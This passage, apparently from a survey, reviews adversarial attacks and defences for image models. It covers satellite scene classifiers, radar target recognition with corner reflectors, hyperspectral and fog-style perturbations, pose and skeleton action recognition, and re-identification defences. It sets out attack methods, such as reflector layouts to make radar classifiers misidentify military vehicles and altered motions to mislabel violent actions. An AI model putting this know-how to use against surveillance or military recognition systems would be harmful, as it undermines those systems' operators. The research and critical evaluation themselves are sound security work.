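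The method updates the image repeatedly with momentum. The formula in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) divides the accumulated gradient by its largest entry instead of taking its sign, so only the pixel value with the largest accumulated gradient changes by the full step size. Taking the sign would change nearly every value by the same amount.

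Xu and Ghamisi use "universal" in their paper's title to mean that one altered image fools many models. Each image still needs its own noise, unlike the attack in which one fixed pattern made a VGG19 network assign most satellite images to three classes. They report high success rates against most of the networks they tested, in scene classification and segmentation, on four data sets. They published the altered images as a benchmark, UAE-RS, which makes it easy to compare models. However, a model that withstands these images may still fail when an attacker computes new noise.

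Another way to improve transfer is to train a better substitute. *Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2025) uses distillation, in which a student network learns from the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to all the classes. For an image labelled only as an airport, the teacher might assign 80% to airport and 15% to railway station, so the student also learns which classes the teacher treats as similar.

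The student is a ResNet-50 with two teachers, another ResNet-50 and a Mamba model, a newer design that captures relations across the whole image, so the student should learn features that matter to both designs. The attack, DMFAA, then estimates which early features matter most. It averages their gradients over copies of the image with altered low frequencies and copies that already contain adversarial noise. It also rotates the image and randomly covers parts of it, since a satellite scene keeps its meaning under such changes.

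The tests covered 14 models, including convolutional networks, transformers, CLIP and Mamba. DMFAA's average success rate exceeded that of the best earlier black-box attacks by more than 3% on AID, 7% on UC Merced and 13% on NWPU-RESISC45. A test on AID alone would have made the method look only slightly useful.

Random transformations such as rotation keep adversarial noise from fitting the substitute model too closely, but a fixed set of them may not suit every image. *Transferability Reinforcement of Adversarial Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, June 2026) therefore makes the choice of transformations part of the attack. Its framework, hierarchical transformation composition, uses several levels of policy networks to choose a sequence of transformations for the image. Reinforcement learning rewards sequences according to the loss at both the feature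 layers and the output.

Fu and colleagues argue that satellite images need this flexibility because foreground and background are hard to separate, so different models rely on different cues. They report the best transfer to date across several architectures on the satellite data sets UC Merced and SIRI-WHU. The reward affects the policy networks rather than constraining the gradient directly, which they say avoids weakening the attack on the substitute model.

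### What "black-box" means in these tests

In all these studies, the attacker lacks the target's weights. They differ in what else the attacker shares with the target:

| Test | Training data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| MUAP, within one data set | Same | Different |
| MUAP, from MSMT17 | Different | Mostly different |
| MetaAttack, original tests | Different | Same |
| Modality Unified Attack, three image types | Same | Different |
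| Modality Unified Attack, other searches | Different | Different |
| AP-Attack, hardest setting | Different | Different |
| Mixup and Mixcut | Apparently the same | Mostly different |
| DMFAA | Same | Mostly different |
| Universal pose patterns, 2019 | Same | Different |

The rows with different data and a different architecture are the most relevant to an outsider attacking a private system. Sharing only the training data can make an attack look far stronger: AP-Attack's figure is 89.4% with shared data and 72.4% without. The 72.4% comes from a single pair of data sets, DukeMTMC and Market-1501, so it may not hold for other cameras.

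Attackers of satellite models have an additional advantage when the substitute and the target share a data set, because they then know the exact list of classes. Pose models share a fixed list of joints regardless of data set. Even so, the universal pose patterns of 2019 lost most of their effect on other models trained on the same data.

None of the re-identification attacks in the table was tested on a commercial matching system. Yang and colleagues tested IDE and PCB on public benchmarks, although their title refers to real-world models. The satellite studies also used public data sets and standard network designs. Wang and colleagues came closest to a commercial test in 2020, with a small trial on Baidu's attribute service, which does not match people.

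## Attacks shaped by the sensor and the atmosphere

An attack that transfers well may still consist of noise that no satellite could have recorded. Gradient attacks set each pixel value separately, but an object on the ground or a patch of haze affects many values together. Some later attacks therefore optimise a description of the object or haze and compute the pixels from it.

### Bright points in a radar image

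Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to the object that reflected it. Combining the echoes from successive positions, including their phases, gives the object's position along the flight path. Flat surfaces mostly reflect the pulses away from the radar and look dark, while corners and edges reflect them back and look bright. A tank therefore appears as a few bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulses don't reach.

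*Physics-oriented adversarial attacks on SAR image target recognition*, by Cui, Guo and colleagues, stresses that SAR images are formed through imaging equations, unlike camera images. For FGSM noise to brighten one pixel and darken the next, an object would have to return echoes that happen to produce that pattern. A real reflector produces a blurred spot with faint side lobes, spread over several pixels.

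### Optimising reflectors instead of pixels

In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng and colleagues (2022) add up to three such spots to an image. They use a standard model that treats the radar's signal as a sum of echoes from separate reflectors. In simplified form, the added signal is

$$E(f,\varphi)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,h_i(f,\varphi)\,\exp\!\Big(-j\,\frac{4\pi f}{c}\,(x_i\cos\varphi+y_i\sin\varphi)\Big)$$

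Here *f* is the radar frequency, φ the viewing angle and *c* the speed of light. Reflector *i* has strength *A*ᵢ and position (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), and *h*ᵢ describes its type, length and orientation. The exponential is the phase shift from the pulse's trip to the reflector and back. A Fourier transform turns the signal into an image *I*(Θ), where Θ contains all the reflectors' parameters, and the attacker solves

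$$\max_{\Theta}\;L\big(x+I(\Theta),\,y\big)$$

Each reflector has seven parameters, so an attacker using three reflectors has 21 numbers to adjust, compared with 7,744 pixels in an 88-by-88 image. The method starts from 100 random sets of reflectors and takes up to 90 gradient-sign steps from each. It sometimes keeps a step that lowers the loss, because the search otherwise gets stuck easily.

The tests used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, taken from the air at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Peng and colleagues attacked eight networks on 1,000 images that all eight had classified correctly. The table gives the share of images misclassified after the attack.

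| Attacked network | One reflector | Two reflectors | Three reflectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.3% | 87.4% | 93.0% |
| AConvNet, designed for SAR | 60.4% | 82.4% | 91.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.5% | 62.8% | 74.8% |
| Average of all eight | 53.7% | 77.1% | 87.2% |

The spots also remain effective after image processing. After a median filter, three reflectors still fooled the networks in 62.7% of cases, while PGD's success rate fell from 53.8% to 7.6%. The comparison favours the reflectors, because Peng and colleagues matched the average change over the whole image. This limited PGD to changing each pixel by about 1.4 grey levels out of 255, while a reflector concentrates its change on a small area.

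Restricting the attack to reflectors made it less transferable than some unrestricted attacks. Three reflectors computed on one network fooled the others in 25.7% of cases on average, compared with 44.3% for a version of PGD that altered about as many pixels but could set them freely.

The attack does not model the physics correctly where a reflector overlaps the vehicle. Peng and colleagues add the brightness of the two images, citing the linearity of the Fourier transform. But linearity holds for the signal with its phase, which a brightness image no longer contains. Depending on their phases, echoes with strengths of 1 and 0.5 can combine to anything between 0.5 and 1.5. At MSTAR's frequency of 9.6 GHz, moving a reflector 8 millimetres towards the radar reverses the phase of its echo, so an attacker could hardly control the result.

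Success also depended on where the search started. In a smaller test with one reflector, the attack succeeded in 45.6% of cases when the search started on the vehicle or in its shadow, and in 20.9% when it started in the background. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) object that a shadow sends back no radar signal, so a reflector placed there would not show up. Peng and colleagues did not test starting positions on the vehicle alone, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on impossible positions.

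### Reflectors for an unknown viewing angle

The 2022 attack computes new reflectors for each image, so the attacker has to know the radar's viewing angle in advance. Lemeire and colleagues remove this requirement by using trihedral corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates that meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. Each reflector sends the pulse back towards the radar over a horizontal range of about 90 degrees, so four facing different ways cover the full circle.

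For each vehicle, the attack searches for one reflector layout that maximises the classifier's average loss over many viewing angles, as in expectation over transformation. A genetic algorithm adjusts 13 numbers, which set the position and tilt of each of the four reflectors and one rotation shared by all of them. The simulation calculates how much of the pulse each plate returns at a given angle, then runs the echoes through the usual SAR processing.

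| Reflectors, 30 cm on each side | AConvNet fooled |
|---|---|
| Three | 40.7% |
| Four | 69.1% |
| Four, placed and tilted at random | 7.4% |
| Eight | 82.2% |

The random layout, which serves as a control, shows that a bright spot near the vehicle rarely fools the classifier by itself. Comparing the four-reflector result with the earlier attack's 91.9% understates it, because the radar detects only about one of the four reflectors at a time. A closer comparison is with a single reflector tailored to each image, which fooled AConvNet in 60.4% of cases, although the networks and reflector strengths differed.

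"Unknown angle" mostly means unknown compass direction in these tests, because MSTAR contains only two elevation angles, two degrees apart, for seven of the ten vehicles. The simulation also adds the reflectors' echoes to the unaltered image, so a reflector hidden behind the tank would still return a signal. The objection about shadows therefore applies to this attack too.

*幅值调制引导的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法*, a Chinese paper on SAR attacks that adjust reflection strength, allows changes only on the vehicle, not its shadow, and keeps the added strengths within the range the radar can record. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, weaken part of the radar return instead of adding bright points. They attack detectors rather than classifiers and model the change on electronic jamming, which interferes with the radar signal.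 They report that the patch lowers detection performance and transfers between models, but they claim only a "strong potential for physical realization".

According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR recognition system. Their reflector model builds on a 1995 method whose predictions closely matched measurements. Those measurements support the calculated echo of a single corner reflector, but they do not show that four reflectors would make a classifier misidentify a real tank. A first physical test would need only a vehicle, a few corner reflectors and a radar flight.

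### Noise across wavelengths

A hyperspectral sensor divides light into many narrow wavelength bands, often more than a hundred, so each pixel contains a spectrum. A classifier can use this spectrum to tell apart materials or crops that look alike in a colour photograph. It usually also uses the surrounding pixels.

Hyperspectral images give a digital attacker many more values to change than colour images do. In an image with 200 bands, a window of 9 by 9 pixels has 16,200 values, compared with 243 in a colour image. Tiny changes across many bands and neighbouring pixels can add up to a wrong label. Producing the same changes on the ground would need a material that reflects slightly more light in one band and slightly less in the next, following the computed pattern. Ordinary paints and plants have much smoother spectra.

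Xu, Du and Zhang (2021) proposed a defence based on the rest of the scene, the self-attention context network, or SACNet. Self-attention replaces a pixel's features with a weighted average over the image:

$$z_i=\sum_j w_{ij}v_j,\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

Here *v*ⱼ are the features of pixel *j*, and the weight *w*ᵢⱼ is larger for pixels that the network scores as more relevant to pixel *i*. Suppose a positive value means "meadow", and an attack pushes one pixel from 0.9 to −0.5. If that pixel has a weight of 0.1 and the other meadow pixels stay at 0.9, the average is 0.76 and the label stays "meadow". If the attack pushes all the meadow pixels to −0.5, the average is also −0.5 and the label changes. Context helps against noise that affects pixels differently, but an attacker who knows the network can try to shift the context as well.

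The independent evidence favours SACNet. *Masked Spatial-Spectral Autoencoders Are Excellent Hyperspectral Defenders* (2022) compares it with other classifiers under several attacks on three data sets. Plain networks did worst, networks that refined the spectrum or used local surroundings did somewhat better, and SACNet remained competitive under every attack. The paper attributes SACNet's performance to its use of global context, although the networks also differed in other ways.

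Attacks have since begun to use the data's structure too. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) transforms the image across its two spatial dimensions and wavelength to make the noise transfer better to other models.

### Fog computed for a classifier

Optical satellites often photograph the ground through haze or cloud, so an attacker can disguise noise as weather. Earlier attacks imitated snow, fog, shadows and sun flares, but the shapes often looked artificial. FogFool, the attack Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) present in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, starts from Perlin noise, long used in computer graphics for clouds and smoke.

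Perlin noise begins with a grid over the image and a random arrow at each grid point. For every pixel, the method takes the dot product of the arrow at each of its grid cell's four corners and the pixel's offset from that corner, then blends the four results smoothly. FogFool adds up six layers of this noise, each half as strong as the one before and on a grid twice as fine. The coarsest layer contributes about half the total strength, which gives the fog its large, soft shapes.

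With the paper's settings, and with pixel values from 0 to 1, the foggy image is

$$x^{*}=0.4\,x+0.48\,C+0.12$$

where *C* is the fog pattern, also between 0 and 1. Every pixel keeps 40% of its original value, so the fog is equally opaque everywhere and only its brightness varies. Where *C* is 0, a white roof drops from 1 to 0.52, as if under dark smoke. In real fog, the scene shows through more clearly where the fog is thin.

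The attack then adjusts *C* in 20 gradient-sign steps of 1/255 each and smooths it slightly after every step. FogFool has no formal perturbation budget, but apart from the smoothing, these steps can change a pixel by at most 0.48 × 20 = 9.6 grey levels, so the adversarial part is about as large as in many ordinary attacks. The remaining fog is random and mainly lowers the contrast. At this density, unoptimised random fog left most models with over 90% of their clean accuracy, whereas the optimised fog fooled the models in 96.8% of cases on UC Merced and almost always on NWPU-RESISC45.

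To test transfer, Zhuang and colleagues computed the fog on three networks together and applied it to five others. The table compares the fog's success rates with those of TI-FGSM, a gradient-smoothing attack that had the best average of the seven earlier methods.

| Unseen model | UC Merced, FogFool | UC Merced, TI-FGSM | NWPU, FogFool | NWPU, TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.2% | 19.4% | 74.6% | 48.4% |
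| VGG16 | 41.8% | 40.6% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| ResNet101 | 56.8% | 61.8% | 89.1% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet201 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.6% | 68.9% | 87.5% | 84.6% |
| Average | 51.6% | 50.6% | 83.7% | 76.3% |

Much of FogFool's lead comes from AlexNet, the oldest of the five models. Without AlexNet, TI-FGSM leads by 5 points on UC Merced, and FogFool leads by about 3 points on NWPU. FogFool also adds its noise to an image that has already lost 60% of its contrast. Running TI-FGSM on images with the same amount of random fog would show whether the optimised fog pattern transfers better or any noise works better in fog.

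The results after image processing are also mixed. After total variation minimisation, which smooths an image while keeping its main edges, FogFool had a success rate of 68.3% on DenseNet121, compared with 23.8% for PGD. JPEG compression reduced FogFool's success rate on ResNet50 from 96.6% to 30.1%, barely above AutoAttack's 28.1%. Large, soft fog shapes should survive JPEG compression easily, so the part that fools the classifier is probably finer than the fog itself.

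Zhuang and colleagues blend the fog into the image file and don't test it outdoors, so their term "physically plausible" describes only how it looks. In UC Merced, one pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. Reproducing the fog outdoors would mean controlling its density almost metre by metre across a scene nearly 80 metres wide at the moment the satellite passes, which no known method can do.

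*Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) stays closer to natural weather. Its attack searches for the parameters of a cloud generated from Perlin noise instead of adjusting single pixels, and it doesn't need the classifier's gradients. A similar cloud might occur by chance, but an attacker couldn't put it in the sky. Both attacks require access to the image file. Their advantage over ordinary noise is that an analyst may mistake the result for bad weather.

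## Pose attacks in video and action recognition, 2021 to 2026

A pose estimator's keypoints are often the input to another model, unlike a satellite classifier's label, which is often the end result. An action recogniser, for example, takes a skeleton sequence (the joint positions from a series of video frames) and labels it "throwing", "drinking" or "falling". Skeletons leave out the background, clothing and lighting, which have little to do with the action. However, the action model never receives the video frames, so it can't use them to correct a misplaced joint.

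### How a pose error spreads

How much a pose error affects action recognition depends on the action. If the pose estimator misplaces a wrist by 10 centimetres, drinking may look like making a phone call, but jumping still looks like jumping. Errors also do more damage when they go in the same direction in every frame, because random errors partly cancel out over many frames.

Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, tested how an attack affects a pose estimator and an action recognition model used in sequence. They altered 240 skeleton sequences from NTU RGB+D, a large collection of recorded actions, and used computer graphics to make videos of people performing the altered movements. The pose estimator VNect recovered 3D skeletons from these videos and passed them to the action model ST-GCN.

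| Input to ST-GCN | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original skeletons, full test set | 88.3% |
| Skeletons recovered from rendered video, no attack | 53.3% |
| Skeletons recovered from rendered video, attacked | 38.9% |

Rendering and pose estimation lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points without any attack, and the attack lowered it by another 14. When the altered skeletons went directly into ST-GCN, changes of up to about 3% of body height produced a chosen wrong label in 99.6% of cases. The attack therefore lost most of its effect in the rendered videos, even though that test used a version that allows larger changes towards the ends of the limbs.

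### Changing the skeleton sequence itself

A skeleton with 25 joints has only 75 coordinates per frame, and viewers quickly notice a bone that changes length or a joint that trembles. Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *BASAR*, presented an attack that handles these constraints and needs only the action model's final label. It works backwards from a wrong answer:

1. Start with a different motion, one that the model already assigns to another class.
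2. Take a small random step sideways, to avoid getting stuck.
3. Move towards the original motion, with a smaller step if the label switches back to the correct one.
4. Adjust the result to restore the bone lengths, keep the joint angles within human limits and match the original's accelerations.

The attack repeats steps 2 to 4 up to several thousand times. In step 3, the new motion is

$$\tilde{x}=x'+\beta\,(x-x')$$

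where *x* is the original motion, *x*′ the current altered one and β the step size.

BASAR had a success rate of 100% on three action models and three data sets. This figure means little, because the search begins with a wrong label and accepts only changes that keep it wrong. An older image attack with the same design also reached 100%, but it badly distorted the skeletons. The extended study, *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022), compares BASAR's 100% in targeted attacks with at most 30.3% for other methods. The comparison is uneven for the same reason.

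A better measure is how natural the final motion looks. The table gives the share of altered motions that preserved bone lengths and stayed within joint limits in every frame, for untargeted attacks on two of the data sets.

| Action model | HDM05 | NTU |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.6% | 4.7% |
| MS-G3D | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| SGN | 60.5% | 29.0% |

Diao and colleagues conclude that physically plausible adversarial motions are common, but this holds for only some combinations of model and data. Noise in NTU's recordings may explain some of the low values.

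Fifty people also viewed altered HDM05 motions. In about 90% of trials, they judged the altered motion to look the same as the original. In another test, viewers chose between the true label and the model's wrong one. They preferred the true label in 88% of trials for ST-GCN but only 67% for SGN. People therefore agreed with the supposedly fooled model in a third of SGN's trials, so some of these attacks had changed the action itself.

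Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, use a diffusion model trained to turn noise into natural-looking motions of a requested class. At each step, the attack adds noise to both the original motion and the current altered version. The diffusion model then removes a little of the noise from each, conditioned on the true class for the original and on a random wrong class for the altered version. The difference between the two results determines the next change. The attack uses the action recognition model's predicted label only to decide when to stop.

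The method succeeded in 99 to 100% of cases. On 100STYLE, a clean motion-capture dataset, its altered motions were much closer to natural ones than those from gradient attacks, with a Fréchet distance of 19.6 compared with 166 for iterated FGSM (lower is better). On the noisier NTU60, iterated FGSM did better, with a distance of 3.7 compared with 10.5 for the new method. The paper's numerical quality measures don't show whether an altered motion still depicts the original action, which matters because the method steers motions towards another class.

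These attacks require access that an outsider seldom has. The skeleton sequence exists only inside the system, between the pose estimator and the action model. BASAR doesn't need the action model's weights, but it must feed that model thousands of altered skeleton sequences and then replace the real sequence with an altered one. Someone with that much control could often change the final label directly. An attacker is more likely to have access to the video before pose estimation, and the attack then has to remain effective through both models.

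### OKS Attack, step by step

Mroczek and Kepski's OKS Attack targets the video frames and needs the predicted keypoints but no weights, gradients or confidence scores. It adapts an earlier attack on object trackers, which measured success by how little the predicted box overlapped the original one. Box overlap is a poor measure of pose errors because if a model swaps a person's left and right arms, the box around the skeleton stays the same, while object keypoint similarity (OKS) drops.

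For each frame, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Run the pose estimator on the clean frame and keep its prediction as the reference, so that the attack needs no hand-labelled joints.
2. Add strong random noise to the frame, enough to give a very different pose. This noisy image provides the starting direction for the search.
3. Generate 30 random changes to the current noise that leave its overall strength the same.
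4. Run the pose estimator on all 30 candidates and keep the one with the lowest score.
5. Add a small step that changes the noise's strength, and clip the noise to 10 grey levels per pixel.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 15 rounds, then use the final noise, slightly weakened, as the starting point for the next frame.

The score in step 4 combines two similarities:

$$S=0.9\;\mathrm{OKS}(P_t,Q)+0.1\;\mathrm{OKS}(P_{t-1},Q)$$

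*Q* is the candidate's predicted pose, and *P*ₜ and *P*ₜ₋₁ are the clean predictions for the current and previous frames. A candidate with similarities of 0.6 to *P*ₜ and 0.5 to *P*ₜ₋₁ scores 0.59. Another with similarities of 0.5 and 0.7 has a lower score, 0.52, and is chosen because the current frame counts nine times as much as the previous one.

The query limit is 2 + 2 × 15 × 30 = 902 per frame, so a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second could take up to 270,600 queries. An attacker could run that many on their own copy of the pose estimator, but the operator of a remote service would probably notice.

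### Results on sports videos

Mroczek and Kepski tested the attack on Penn Action, a set of 2,326 sports videos in 15 action classes. They attacked two top-down pose estimators, built on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and two sizes of YOLO-Pose, which finds people and joints in a single pass. The action model, PoseC3D, turns the keypoints into a stack of heatmaps over time and classifies the stack.

Wang et al. found that even blur and pixelation easily confuse pose estimators, so tests of adversarial attacks need a comparison with ordinary noise. Mroczek and Kepski gave random noise the same perturbation budget and number of queries as the attack.

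| Pose estimator | Fall in OKS under attack | Action accuracy, clean | Random noise | OKS Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.132 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.149 | 73.5% | 72.4% | 66.3% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 0.080 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 0.115 | 71.7% | 65.3% | 57.9% |

The attack lowered action accuracy by 6.2 to 13.9 percentage points. Random noise accounts for only about one point of the drop with the top-down models, but for 4.3 of the 6.9 points with YOLO-Pose M, where the search added 2.7.

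A larger pose error did not always lead to more misclassified actions. MobileNetV2 had the largest drop in OKS, but action recognition accuracy fell almost twice as much with YOLO-Pose S. OKS does not account for which joints matter for the action.

Mroczek and Kepski report that poses deteriorated much more in videos whose predicted action changed, but this holds only for ResNet-50. Its OKS fell by 0.20 in those videos and by 0.12 in the others, while MobileNetV2's fell by 0.12 and 0.13 respectively. With both models, the videos whose action label changed had lower OKS before the attack, so a poor initial pose looks like the more consistent warning sign of a changed label.

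### Losing the person before the pose

A top-down system can fail because the pose network misplaces joints or because the person detector supplies a bad box or no box. To separate these causes, Mroczek and Kepski replaced the boxes the detector produced under attack, first with its boxes from the clean frames and then with the data set's hand-labelled boxes.

| Source of the box | Fall in OKS, ResNet-50 | Fall in OKS, MobileNetV2 |
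|---|---|---|
| Detector under attack | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| Detector on the clean frame | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| Hand-labelled | 0.041 | 0.071 |

For ResNet-50, correct boxes removed 69% of the damage, so most of it came through the person detector. For MobileNetV2, they removed about half. Boxes from clean frames removed 59% and 43%, respectively. This comparison is stricter because it removes only the attack's effect on the detector, not the detector's ordinary errors.

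Missed detections account for a large part of this. The average number of lost detections per video rose from 4.9 to 16.3 with ResNet-50 and from 8.6 to 21.6 with MobileNetV2. If the attack treats a missing pose as an OKS of zero, its search will tend to select noise that makes the detector miss the person. The attack may then work mainly by disrupting detection, and a stronger detector might protect the system more than a stronger pose network.

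### How far the results reach

The noise is visible. The attacked frames have a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.68 to 0.71 to the originals, where 1 means identical, and their peak signal-to-noise ratios correspond to an average change of about 8 grey levels. In the viewer test by Shah and colleagues, about half the people noticed noise with ε = 8 when the original was beside it.

Mroczek and Kepski used a random 35% of the test videos, balanced by class, to save computation. Their action model was not trained on Penn Action, so they mapped its labels to that data set's 15 classes. A model trained on Penn Action might tolerate larger pose errors, so the accuracy losses apply to this particular combination of model and data. In scenes with several people, they used the hand-labelled box to choose the right skeleton. An attacker would need another way to choose it.

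### Attacks with less visible noise

Researchers have tried to make the noise in single images less visible, mostly with full access to the model. The table gives average precision on COCO for several attacks, including the 2023 local attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, which alters about 4% of the pixels. The SSIM values are for HigherHRNet.

| Attack | HigherHRNet | DEKR | ViTPose | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
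| None | 67.1 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 1 |
| PGD on all pixels | 46.3 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 0.56 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 65.1 | 66.4 | 63.3 | 0.93 |
| Local attack | 60.5 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 0.93 |

The local attack is much less visible than PGD but lowers precision by only 6 to 7 points. Raising the share of altered pixels to 38% reduced HigherHRNet's precision to 53.7 and SSIM to 0.75, so the attack lost most of its advantage in visibility before it lowered precision as much as PGD.

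The PGD attack in the table looks weak. In earlier tests by Shah and colleagues, a ten-step attack with half this budget left even the least affected single-person model with about 20% of its score, whereas HigherHRNet kept 69% here. The models and scores differ, but a better-tuned PGD attack with a smaller budget might be stronger and less visible.

The published main results match the setting that picks pixels for their effect on the heatmaps and ignores how visible the change is. When both criteria had equal weight, precision fell only to 63.9.

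*Adversarial learning for coordinate regression through k-layer penetrating representation* changes very few pixels, chosen by how strongly they correlate with features in a hidden layer. It applies this method to both 2D and 3D pose estimation. *LatentStealth* (2025) attacks models that estimate body shape as well as pose. It uses only the model's output, makes a strictly limited number of queries, and aims for noise that the system's owner won't notice.

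Mroczek and Kepski cite two further studies from 2026. *Generating Imperceptible Perturbations to Attack Human Pose Estimation Networks* uses keypoint similarity in a white-box attack. *Transferable adversarial attacks on human pose estimation* aims to make noise work across models.

### Physical attacks on pose

All of these pose attacks are digital. Shah and colleagues named "t-shirt attacks" as future work in 2019. Liu, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method can't be used in physical space, and Mroczek and Kepski again left physical attacks to future work in 2026. No physical attack designed for a pose estimator seems to have been published in the meantime, although a less well-known one may exist.

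The closest physical results come from clothing that hides people from detectors, such as the outfits of Zhou and colleagues. Such clothing should also defeat top-down pose systems, but they did not test it on pose estimators. It is also meant to hide a person, not to make a standing person appear to lie down.

Attackers might also change how they move. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) warns that someone could perform a violent action slightly differently so that the model labels it as normal. It limits changes in bone length, joint angle and speed so that a person could reproduce the movement. Liu, Akhtar and Mian likewise suggest imitating the altered movement in front of the camera, but their video test used rendered figures that followed the computed motion exactly. A real person would have to make the right small deviations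 at the right moments, and the pose estimator's own errors could easily hide them.

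## Defences and how well they hold

Nearly all the attacks described so far ran against models that nobody had tried to protect. The best-established protection is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers for the altered images. Training then looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

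The inner maximum is the attack, which may change each pixel value by up to ε, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. An eight-step attack needs eight extra gradient computations for every update, so training takes roughly nine times as long.

How well a defence holds depends on the attack used to test it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, for instance by following the gradients of the protected model. Noise made for the unprotected model is a much easier test, and a defence that passes only that test may fail once the attacker learns of it.

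### Robustness in a layer that re-identification discards

Adversarial training trains a network to give the right class under attack. The class layer can help by ignoring the parts of the embedding that noise disturbs most. Re-identification systems discard this layer after training and rank images by the distance between their embeddings, which counts every part, including those that noise disturbs most.

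Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and noise can shift the first by 1 but hardly affects the second. A class layer that gives the first number a weight of zero is safe from this noise. The ranking is not:

| | Probe | Squared distance to her gallery image at (0, 0.4) | Squared distance to a stranger at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (0, 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| After the attack | (1, 0.5) | 1.01 | 0.17 |

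The class scores are the same in both rows, but the search now returns the stranger.

In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense* (AAAI 2026), Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect in an ordinary classifier. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then froze the encoder and retrained only the class layer on clean images. Accuracy under PGD attack fell from 53.1% to 50.2%. Most of the robustness was therefore in the encoder, although the paper calls the loss significant.

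A test on re-identification also supports the explanation. One model was trained on attacks against the class scores and another on attacks against the distance used to rank matches. Under the furthest-negative attack, which pulls a probe towards the least similar person, rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 was 47.9% for the first model and 52.3% for the second. Under the self-metric attack, it was 58.2% for the first and 68.7% for the second. These results favour training re-identification models on attacks against the distance.

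The other difficulty is that the network must recognise people it was not trained on. The training objective rewards stability only around images of the 750 people in the training set. Whether that stability carries over to new people depends on how much the network has learned about people in general, as opposed to these 750 people and the cameras that recorded them.

### From 18 to 55 per cent on Market-1501

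Zhou and colleagues compared their defence with several older ones. Bai and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data once, before training began. Bouniot and colleagues generated new ones throughout training, which is the standard method. DAS, the best earlier defence, varies the perturbation budget during training. The table gives rank-1 accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 under the furthest-negative attack.

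| Defence | Clean | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fewer colour levels and median smoothing | 90.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Adversarial examples made in advance | 91.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 88.2 | 18.1 | 9.4 |
| DAS | 88.4 | 24.9 | 14.5 |
| Dual-invariant defence | 88.2 | 55.2 | 45.9 |

Training on adversarial examples made in advance barely helps, presumably because they were computed for the old weights and the attacker computes new noise for the retrained model. The dual-invariant defence lowers rank-1 accuracy on clean images by about 4 points. It lowers mAP on clean images more, from 78.5 to 68.5, and mAP falls to 32.0 under attack.

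The defence has four parts:

1. A diffusion model generates extra pictures of people who have few, and adds views from other cameras for people whom one camera recorded most of the time.
2. The training noise varies in strength, and its label moves slightly towards the person the attack was aiming at.
3. A second network tries to tell clean embeddings from attacked ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.
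4. Each training batch splits three to one. The model takes a trial step on the larger share, and the final update also counts how well the trial model does on the smaller share. MetaAttack rehearses for new data in much the same way, but for the attacker's benefit.

In the second part, the method first multiplies the noise by 1.5 and then blends the result with the clean image, using a random weight ω between 0.3 and 0.8:

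$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+1.5\,(1-\omega)(\hat{x}-x)$$

Here *x̂* is the attacked image. The factor multiplying the noise ranges from 0.30 to 1.05 and averages about 0.68, so this step usually weakens the noise, despite the word "extension" in its name. Its benefit probably comes from variety.

These four parts explain little of the rise from 18.1% to 55.2%. Without them, the method is adversarial training with the furthest-negative attack, which already reaches 52.3% in Zhou and colleagues' implementation. The new parts therefore add about 3 of the 37 points, and the other 34 come from differences between that implementation and DAS, which uses much the same idea. Zhou and colleagues took the 18.1% and the 24.9% from the earlier DAS paper and did not rerun DAS with their own training settings, so the gap between the two defences under the same settings is unknown.

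The number of images in each training batch matters about as much as the new parts do:

| Images per batch | Plain adversarial training | Dual-invariant defence |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| 64 | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| 128 | 48.4% | 49.4% |
| 256 | 44.6% | 48.8% |

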